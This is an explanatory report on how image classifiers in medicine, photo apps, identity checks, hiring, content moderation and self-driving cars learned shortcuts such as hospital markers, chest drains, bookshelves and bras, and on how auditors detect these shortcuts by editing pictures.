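The network trained on both collections (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two halves of that test. The pooled score is higher because of the pairs of patients that the AUC compares. At the rates above, about 73% of the pairs in the pooled test consist of a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a patient without pneumonia from NIH. A model that ranks patients only by hospital gets all of these right. It gets the opposite pairs wrong, but they make up only about 2% of the total.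 In the remaining 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, so its ranking is random. Its AUC is therefore about 0.86, without using any medical information. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this rule on the test set.

A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart recognised more than 99.9% of the pictures from NIH and from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment or image compression may leave traces across the whole picture.

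The best evidence that the pneumonia networks exploited this is an experiment in which the researchers changed only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test pictures and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled pictures and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

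The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in the main comparison is less certain than it looks, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on both collections had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so pooling the data may not have made it worse. But pooling badly inflated the AUC that a developer would have advertised.

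A hospital that trains a model on its own patients can have the same problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. The study simulated screening on stored X-rays, and no patient's care depended on it.

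### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, looked for such clues in 23,557 hip X-rays from a single hospital system, Mount Sinai. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also predict the scanner model perfectly and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority fairly well (AUC 0.79). Doctors probably send patients with a suspected fracture through different departments, and so to different scanners, than patients with chronic pain.

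To find out how much the model depended on such clues, the researchers compared each fracture picture with a picture of an unbroken hip from a similar patient. If the two patients are close in age, for example, age can't help the model tell them apart. Matching by age and sex barely changed the AUC (0.76). Also matching by body mass index, pain and recent falls reduced it to 0.67. When the researchers added hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC fell to about 0.52, no better than guessing.

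The model found about three quarters of the fractures in every comparison, but in effect it flagged the sort of patient who tends to have a broken hip. It wrongly flagged 49 of 209 unbroken hips when the researchers chose these at random, and 128 of 204 when they fully matched them to the broken ones.

The model was weak, though. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers before fitting the final step, which may have removed thin fracture lines. They ran the same matching test on a stronger model from Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used detailed images of the area around the hip joint and labels that people had partly checked. However, its patients all came from emergency departments and there were fewer recorded variables to match, so the test was somewhat easier to pass. Still, it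 seems that hip-fracture models don't have to depend on hospital routines, and that they are more likely to if they can't detect the fracture well.

A model that uses such clues can also mislead a doctor who already knows them. Suppose a model gives a high risk partly because the image contains signs of an elderly patient who fell. A doctor who then raises the risk estimate further for the same reasons has counted those facts twice. Researchers simulated this using a statistical rule in place of real doctors. Combining the model's output with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together. The researchers tested the fracture model itself only on stored X-rays.

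### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air gets into the space around a lung and the lung partly or wholly collapses. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so a drain on an X-ray generally means that a doctor has already diagnosed the collapse and begun to treat it. Hospital archives contain many such X-rays, and the drain is much easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. A network trained on them can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It will then find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and miss undiagnosed patients, who can die without treatment.

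Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, found the problem by looking through the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH collection. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the test pictures for drains, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. Drains were present in 80% of the cases. The three AUCs don't quite fit together, since a weighted average of the two groups would be about 0.91 if both were compared with the same pictures of patients without the condition. This discrepancy matters little because the gap between the groups is much larger.

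An overall detection rate can hide the danger. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and that the model detects 95% of these patients and 50% of the 20 without a drain. Its overall detection rate is 86%, which may sound good enough for a screening tool, even though the model misses half of the 20 patients whom screening could have helped.

The labels may have encouraged the shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the NIH labels came from written reports and that some pictures taken after treatment are still labelled positive. If the lung has already expanded again, the drain may be the only sign left in the picture, so training would reward the network for responding to it.

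The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. Collapsed lungs without a drain may be smaller on average, and so harder for anyone to see. Oakden-Rayner's team also didn't edit drains out of pictures to test whether the scores changed. They did show that clustering software could have pointed an auditor towards the problem. They clustered the collapsed-lung pictures by the network's activations, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the pictures in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays, so an auditor can't rely on it.

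Poor results in a subgroup don't always come from a shortcut. The Adelaide hip model, which had passed Badgeley's matching test, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, and there were only 38 of them. The collapsed-lung network was a public reproduction of a published research model, and Oakden-Rayner's team warned that patients could be harmed if a hospital or regulator trusted the overall figure.

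### Ink and rulers on skin

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affects a melanoma-detection network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles (107 benign and 23 melanomas) with and without ink.

The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures to leave little but the mole, the number fell to 3. The network found 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so the ink caused false alarms but no missed cancers. The false alarms barely lowered the AUC, from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised the scores of benign moles above the network's threshold for melanoma but left most of them below the scores of the actual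 melanomas.

This is better evidence about the cause than the collapsed-lung study provides, because each mole served as its own comparison. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the training pictures of melanomas contained more ink than those of benign moles, but they didn't test this. Cropping the pictures also produced fewer false alarms than leaving the skin unmarked, so other things around the mole may have caused false alarms too.

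The network was a real product, but the researchers took the pictures for the study. It is unknown how often doctors submit inked moles to it in practice, and a doctor who has inked a mole has probably already decided to examine or remove it. A clinic can also easily avoid the problem by photographing the mole before marking it. The same research group has studied other distractions in pictures given to a market-approved network. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021) examined scale bars, and *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, by Kommoss, Winkler and colleagues, examined dark corners.

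Many writers pair the ink finding with a story about a network that treated rulers as a sign of cancer because doctors tend to lay rulers beside worrying moles. They usually credit the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary on two letters to a journal. Its abstract mentions only general hurdles and possible pitfalls. The mechanism is plausible, but the ink study is the better citation for an auditor who needs a measured effect.

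### COVID-19 and the two collections

Early in the pandemic, many research teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Several teams had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Their networks could then predict the label from any consistent difference between the sources, a more extreme version of the pneumonia problem.

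DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. In their second, the X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The team trained and audited hundreds of networks because published descriptions could fit many slightly different ones, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

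Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out pictures from the same dataset. On pictures from the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half their margin over guessing. A news release from the team's university (Allen School, 2021) overstates the loss by describing it as accuracy falling by half. The team had expected networks trained on the Spanish dataset to do better, because all its pictures came from one region, but they failed in much the same way.

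The team considered other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excessive complexity wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Some Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory but had no visible signs on the X-ray for a network to detect, but the drop can't be explained by those patients alone.

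Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then edited the X-rays to test whether such features affected the network's predictions. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the network's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The infected patient's score fell but remained clearly positive, so the marker was one clue among several. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the infected group, also raised the score.

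A test at another hospital can't rule out shortcuts, because some work in both places. The researchers found that networks can detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, at hospitals they weren't trained on. If infected patients differ from others in these respects everywhere, a network can use the differences and still pass the test. Even the AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore be partly due to shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a COVID-19 study from 2026, tested its network on images from an independent hospital but didn't mask markers or borders to look for shortcuts, which it lists as a limitation.

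Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness. If one can tell infected from uninfected patients, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. Differences in sharpness and contrast distinguished the two groups in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This result covers only two kinds of shortcut and doesn't establish that any particular diagnostic network uses them.

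At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. According to the Allen School, it's unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals are wary of liability. His team audited networks built in a similar way. Nobody has linked COVID-Net to a wrong diagnosis.

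### Age, sex and race in the scan

Networks can predict patients' personal characteristics from their scans. Badgeley and colleagues used networks to predict age and sex from hip X-rays with better-than-chance accuracy. In 2022, a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists can't do. The team could not identify the features that made this possible.

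A network that can infer a patient's sex does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. When Badgeley's team matched patients by age and sex, their fracture model did almost as well as before, so it relied little on those traits. But if a disease is more common among older patients in the training data, a network can raise the score of any patient who looks old, which produces more false alarms among older patients and more missed cases among younger ones. In 2024 a team led by Yuzhe Yang found that medical imaging networks use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for them narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups at the original hospitals, but often not at new ones.

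A network can also perform differently for two groups without responding to the group itself. Earlier studies had found that collapsed-lung models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced a large part of this difference to chest drains, which were not equally common in the two sexes. The difference was statistically significant on the usual mix of patients (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the data by drains (p > 0.1), although this doesn't prove that it fell to zero. The result is also further evidence that such networks respond to drains.

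In the earlier invented example, the model detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. If these rates are the same for men and women, but 90% of the men and only 60% of the women have drains, the model will detect 90.5% of the men's collapsed lungs and 77% of the women's. Removing all information about sex from the network would not change this gap, so the developers would have to address the model's reliance on drains.

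An auditor who compares groups should therefore give each group the same mix of conditions, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* did. Such a comparison still covers only recorded attributes, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that patient records omit many properties of the image signal that can degrade a model's performance. For example, sorting patients by age, sex and race will not find a fault that depends on the settings of the X-ray machine.

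### Reports of harm from devices in use

The most prominent recent reports of injury involve the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations and isn't an image classifier. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced that it had added AI to the device. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

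Most of the reports concerned wrong information about the position of instruments, according to Babel's *Medical device manufacturers are actively integrating AI into their devices*. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify their claims, and FDA reports aren't meant to determine causes (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*). Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

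The rise from eight reports to more than 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. The number of operations may have grown, and surgeons may have become more inclined to report problems after the change. A comparison would need the number of operations before and after the change, and logs of what the software displayed in each case. People were hurt while a deployed system was in use, but it is still only alleged that errors in the AI caused their injuries.

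For image-analysis software in the strict sense, the official records are even less informative. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing their safety. Recall records list a root cause, but usually as a broad category such as "software design". The most common categories are much the same for AI devices as for others, and an auditor could not tell from any of them that a network had relied on a drain or a hospital's marker.

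Errors caused by shortcuts are also unlikely to enter these records. If a network misses a collapsed lung because the image shows no drain, the doctor sees a negative result and, perhaps hours later, a patient who is getting worse. Radiologists miss collapsed lungs too, so this looks like an ordinary oversight. Someone would have to compare many missed cases, as Oakden-Rayner did, to notice what they had in common, and a hospital can do that only if it keeps each image with its score and the software version. The FDA now has fewer staff to request such data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the division that deals with imaging software have left or lost their jobs.

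## Photo labels, identity checks, hiring and driving

Most people come across image classifiers in photo apps, passport applications, job interviews and social media feeds. They can't see inside these models and rarely see the scores, but anyone who can submit pictures can change one thing at a time and compare the results. Journalists tested a hiring tool and several image filters this way, and found particular objects that changed the scores. After a fatal crash in Arizona, federal investigators could learn more because the car had logged its classifications.

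### Gorillas in Google Photos

Google released its Photos app in May 2015, which labelled the people, places and things in users' pictures. A couple of months later, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a word with a long history as a racist insult. Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem, as Grant and Hill (2023) recounted in The New York Times. This case has the highest grade of evidence, although the harm was an insult rather than an arrest or injury.

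Eight years later, Grant and Hill checked the app with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, even though some of the pictures showed primates. The only primates the app found were lemurs. Apple's photo app failed in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 587* adds that Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals at all and that Amazon's app used labels that were too broad.

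Forty-four pictures are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, an app that can find a kangaroo and a lemur but not a gorilla has probably blocked the label, as Google said in 2015 that it would. The block prevents the insult but makes some zoo pictures harder to find. It changes only what the app displays, so the underlying network may still confuse the same pictures. An auditor who counted how often the app labels Black people as gorillas would find no errors, whether or not Google had fixed the model. To find out, she would need the network's scores before the block is applied.

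The cause of the original error is also unclear. The training pictures may have included too few dark-skinned people, or the network may have relied on something like low contrast in dark pictures. Adding more pictures of dark-skinned people would help with the first problem but might not solve the second. The 2023 results may no longer apply, because Google has since added a search based on its Gemini models. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that Google agreed to let users switch back to the classic version.

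### Passport photographs

In December 2016, Reuters reported that New Zealand's online passport system had rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a man of Asian descent, because it wrongly identified his eyes as closed. Britain's system wrongly identified the mouth of Elaine Owusu, a Black student, as open. In 2020, the BBC tested the British system with photographs of more than 1,000 politicians. The system rated 22% of the photographs of dark-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 14% for light-skinned women, 15% for dark-skinned men and 9% for light-skinned men.

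A message such as "your mouth is open" names the rule that the photograph supposedly broke, but doesn't explain why the software flagged it. The software might have misjudged the shape of the lips or failed to find their edges in poor light. The BBC's comparison can't identify the cause, because the politicians' photographs differed in more than skin tone. It does show that some groups were more likely to have to dispute the software's result or take another picture.

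### The bookshelf behind the applicant

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sells software that analyses applicants' video interviews and scores them on five personality traits, including conscientiousness and neuroticism. In 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested whether an applicant's clothes or surroundings would change the scores. The broadcaster's guide for other journalists, *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), describes the method. The team made several hundred video clips. In some, an actress answered interview questions in various outfits, with the same words and manner each time. For others, video producers recorded a diverse group of people and then edited the recordings. Each comparison was meant to change a single factor.

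Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* summarises the results. The software rated the actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and as much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated an Asian man as much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic with a bookshelf or art behind him than with a plain background. When the producers darkened a Black woman's video, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the company says the software analyses voice and language as well as gestures and facial expressions.

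The edited clips are better evidence than the actress's performances. An actress can't repeat an answer exactly, so a small difference in score between two outfits might come from a smile or a pause. An edited clip keeps the same face, words and timing, so any change in score must come from the edit, though possibly from a side effect of it, such as an unnatural outline around the applicant's head. Researchers who swap the backgrounds of photographs have to watch for the same problem.

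The size of the bookshelf's effect is less clear. Inverse gives the direction of each shift but no scores, and Bayerischer Rundfunk's guide says only that the results sometimes differed considerably. An employer would also want to know how much applicants' scores usually differ. If most are within a few points of each other, even a small shift could decide who gets an interview.

Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". This defence has some merit, because Retorio says on its website that it measures how people come across, not how they see themselves. If human viewers also find an applicant more conscientious in front of a bookshelf, the software may be correctly predicting the viewers' impressions. The correlation would then hold where the model is used, so it would not be spurious under the new-data test, but the bookshelf would still be irrelevant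 to whether the applicant can do the job.

Retorio's *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates, also promises an "unbiased assessment" by something like a colleague "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim to reproduce people's first impressions, since a tool that does so will tend to reproduce their prejudices too. The darkened video gives some reason to doubt the promise about skin colour, though it isn't a direct test, because darkening a video also darkens the wall and the clothes. Either way, an applicant with a poor camera could be at a disadvantage.

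Students at the University of Cambridge built a toy version of such a tool so that people could experiment with it. In AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022), one of the students, Euan Ong, says these tools often find spurious correlations between personality and image properties such as brightness. This is consistent with the result for the darkened video, but the students could only model what they believed companies were using. The test of Retorio measured errors in a deployed system, but it didn't identify anyone who lost a job because of them.

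### Image filters and the bra

Social media companies use classifiers to find violent or pornographic pictures before users see them. Some also score how "racy" (sexually suggestive) a picture is, and a platform can show high-scoring pictures to fewer people. For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann ran hundreds of photographs of men and women through tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other businesses.

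Some of the results were plainly wrong. Microsoft's tool was 82% confident that a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination was "explicitly sexual in nature". Google's tool gave the same picture its highest score for raciness, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Microsoft's tool was also 90% confident that a photograph of a pregnant belly was sexually suggestive.

To find out what the tools were responding to, Mauro photographed himself. These are the scores from Microsoft's tool, along with its scores for a pair of underwear photographs:

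| Picture | Raciness score |
|---|---|
| Mauro in long trousers, bare-chested | Below 22% |
| The same, wearing a bra | 97% |
| With the bra held next to him | 99% |
| Two women in underwear | 96% |
| Two men in underwear | 14% |

Mauro's pictures kept the person and the trousers the same and changed only the bra. The score rose even though the bra covered part of his chest, so the tool was not simply measuring bare skin. The score was just as high when the bra was in the picture but he wasn't wearing it, which suggests that the bra itself was enough to raise the score, whether or not wearing it made him look like a woman to the tool. This tested only one man and one garment. A picture of him holding up a T-shirt would have helped check whether the tool was responding to any piece of clothing in that position.

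The underwear photographs are weaker evidence because the two pictures show different people and differ in many other ways. Mauro's own experiment suggests that the bra is one relevant difference. Women in underwear usually wear bras, so a tool that responds to bras will give them higher scores even if it has no separate response to women's bodies. The effect on women is much the same, but the remedy differs. A developer could add ordinary pictures of bras, such as those in shop catalogues, to the training data with a low raciness label, but this would do little to correct the score for the pregnant belly.

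Bayerischer Rundfunk ran a larger test of four commercial systems, using more than 3,000 pictures that ranged from underwear and sport to business clothes. The systems more often rated pictures of women as racier than pictures of men. The broadcaster repeated the bra experiment on video with its reporter Maximilian Osenstätter. Two of the four systems gave his bare chest a low score, and both rated him as very racy once he put on a black bra. So the effect isn't limited to Mauro or to one product, but it's unclear whether all the systems share it.

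Microsoft disputed the broader conclusion. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said initial results did not suggest a disproportionately high rate of false positives for women. This is hard to weigh against the journalists' findings without knowing which pictures Microsoft used and what it counted as false. Abeba Birhane, who studies large image datasets, told The Guardian that raciness has no single uncontested definition. Mauro's experiment partly avoids this difficulty because, although people may disagree about how racy a bare-chested man is, few would think he becomes far racier when somebody holds a bra beside him.

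Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, suspected that the people who labelled the training pictures were mostly straight men, or came from more conservative places. Either could explain the scores, but the journalists had no access to the training data, so they couldn't test the idea. Testing a model from outside can show that an object changes its output, but not how the model came to depend on that object.

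It is also unclear how much the scores affected what people saw. Mauro posted the two underwear photographs on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Within an hour, the picture of the women had 8 views and the picture of the men had 655. An earlier post with a picture of two women in tube tops had 29 views in an hour, and the same text with another picture had 849. These differences are large, but each comes from a single pair of posts, and views also depend on who is online and what they click on. LinkedIn said it uses automated techniques, human reviewers and member reports, but it did not confirm that it used the tool Mauro had tested.

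The Guardian also interviewed people who said image moderation had harmed their livelihoods. Bec Wood, a photographer in Perth, Australia, takes pictures of pregnancy and breastfeeding and finds all her clients through Instagram. Instagram told her it was removing some pictures and keeping others out of its "explore" tab, and she described 2022 as her worst year. The tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon rated some of her photographs as racy, nude or explicitly sexual. But the journalists did not test the filters of Meta, which owns Instagram, and Meta declined to comment. A similar model may well have caused Wood's losses, but the evidence about the bra can't be applied to her case.

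### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators a playback of the car's sensor data, which let them list what the software had labelled Herzberg as and where it had expected her to go:

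| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
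| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software had detected Herzberg in plenty of time but failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path, mainly because of two rules in its design. First, whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of the object's earlier positions, and without that record it usually treated the object as stationary. Second, it assigned each kind of object a typical goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, so even when the label lasted long enough for the software to estimate a direction, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way.

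The lack of a crossing also mattered, but the NTSB is inconsistent about how. In one passage, it gives this as the reason the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. In a later passage, it treats the wrong label as a separate failure and adds that the software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The later account better fits the NTSB's description of the design, in which a crossing affects where the software expects a pedestrian to go, not whether it recognises one. Even without a crossing, the software could have predicted from Herzberg's movement that she would cross the road, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian.

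As with the cow on sand, the software relied on an assumption about where things normally are. But Uber's engineers had written the assumption into the design, whereas the cow classifier learned its rule from pictures. An auditor could have found Uber's assumption by reading the design and asking what happens when someone crosses away from a junction. Uber could have foreseen that question, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally met people crossing this way and had been trained for it.

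The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car needed about 40 metres to stop within the software's braking limits and had about 22 metres left. It had about 50 metres when the software first labelled Herzberg as a bicycle, so a correct prediction then could just have prevented the crash. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. After that second, the software didn't brake hard, because it was designed not to if hard braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

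The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and its software switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

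Herzberg's death belongs in the highest grade of evidence because, although the car was a prototype, Uber was testing it on a public road. The crash was only loosely a failure of an image classifier. The car had eleven cameras, but according to the log, the labels came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The forward camera's recording shows Herzberg only in about the last two seconds.

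The investigators could trace the failed prediction because the log recorded the label and the predicted path separately and they knew the rules that connected the two. With only the car's speed and steering, they would have known that the car failed to brake but not that its software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. The log doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. To find out, someone would have had to alter the recorded sensor data, for example by removing the bicycle, and run the classification again.

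## Changing the picture and reading heat maps

An audit can start without access to the model's internals, as the journalists' tests of the hiring tool and the image filters did, because the first steps need only labelled pictures and the model's outputs. Heat maps often require more access, and they are most useful for suggesting what to change in the picture next.

### Sorting pictures into groups

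The easiest test is group accuracy, which the auditor can measure on existing photographs. Researchers often practise on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water, or on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* that this approach requires annotations of both the label and the feature, which are impractical to produce for the enormous web collections used to train newer models.

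In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) automated much of the sorting. For each kind of object, they asked GPT-4 to name things that often appear nearby, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly each of these cues was visible. The researchers compared a model's answers on the top 50 or 100 photographs with those on the bottom 50 or 100.

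One of the models they tested was a small version of Qwen3.5, a 2026 vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures. The pictures came from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The model recognised 97.0% of objects when the cue was present and 83.3% when it was absent. It also reported objects that weren't there in 18.8% of pictures with the cue and 1.9% of those without it. These figures are for the cue that produced the largest gap for each object, so a typical cue has a smaller effect.

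As with the collapsed lungs, the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller than one on a street. To find out why a model does worse on one group, the auditor has to change the pictures.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 100 photographs of cows on grass. She cuts out each cow and pastes it, at the same size and in the same position, onto a picture of sand. As a control, she also pastes each cow onto a different picture of grass. These are the classifier's (invented) results:

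| Version of the picture | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 95 |
| Cow pasted onto other grass | 88 |
| Cow pasted onto sand | 60 |

Accuracy is 35 points lower on sand than on the original photographs, but 7 of those points come from the cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and mismatched shadows. The switch from grass to sand accounts for the other 28. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use the same subtraction to define a model's reliance on a cue:

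$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control edit})$$

Here, R is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. Since each cow appears in both edited versions, the auditor can also count the answers that changed. If 30 cows went from right to wrong when the grass became sand, and 2 went from wrong to right, the 95% confidence interval for R runs from about 0.18 to 0.38. A hundred pictures are enough to show that this background matters, but they measure the effect only roughly. If the model returns scores, the auditor should compare those too, because a score can change a lot without changing the answer.

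Reliance also helps to predict errors in a new place. Mohammad and Younis multiply a model's reliance by the share of cases in which the cue misleads, then add the model's ordinary error rate. On a ranch where four in five cows stand on sand, the classifier's expected error would be 5% + 0.8 × 28%, or about 27%. This assumes that real cows on sand affect the model as the edited ones do. Some evidence supports that assumption. When they pasted misleading words onto pictures, the resulting reliance scores predicted which models would be misled by handwritten stickers in real photographs (a rank correlation of 0.93 across nine models that they hadn't used to design the score).

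Passing such a test shows only that a model doesn't rely on the cue tested. Mohammad and Younis studied 18 vision-language models and found that a model's reliance on misleading text did little to predict its reliance on the surrounding scene. Failing the test doesn't show which property the model relies on, because sand differs from grass in colour, texture and brightness. The auditor could tint the sand green to separate colour from the other properties, but she can't easily isolate every property this way.

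### Backgrounds, sizes and positions

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) swapped the backgrounds of pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the researchers pasted the objects onto backgrounds from the same class, and to 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. Changing the class of the background therefore lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Without the same-class pictures as a control, the researchers would have measured a drop of about 20. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, the difference between same-class and random-class backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points.

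In the same study, the researchers found at least one background for 87.5% of objects that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because one such background among many was enough for an object to count. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, which suggested that the problem might shrink as models improved.

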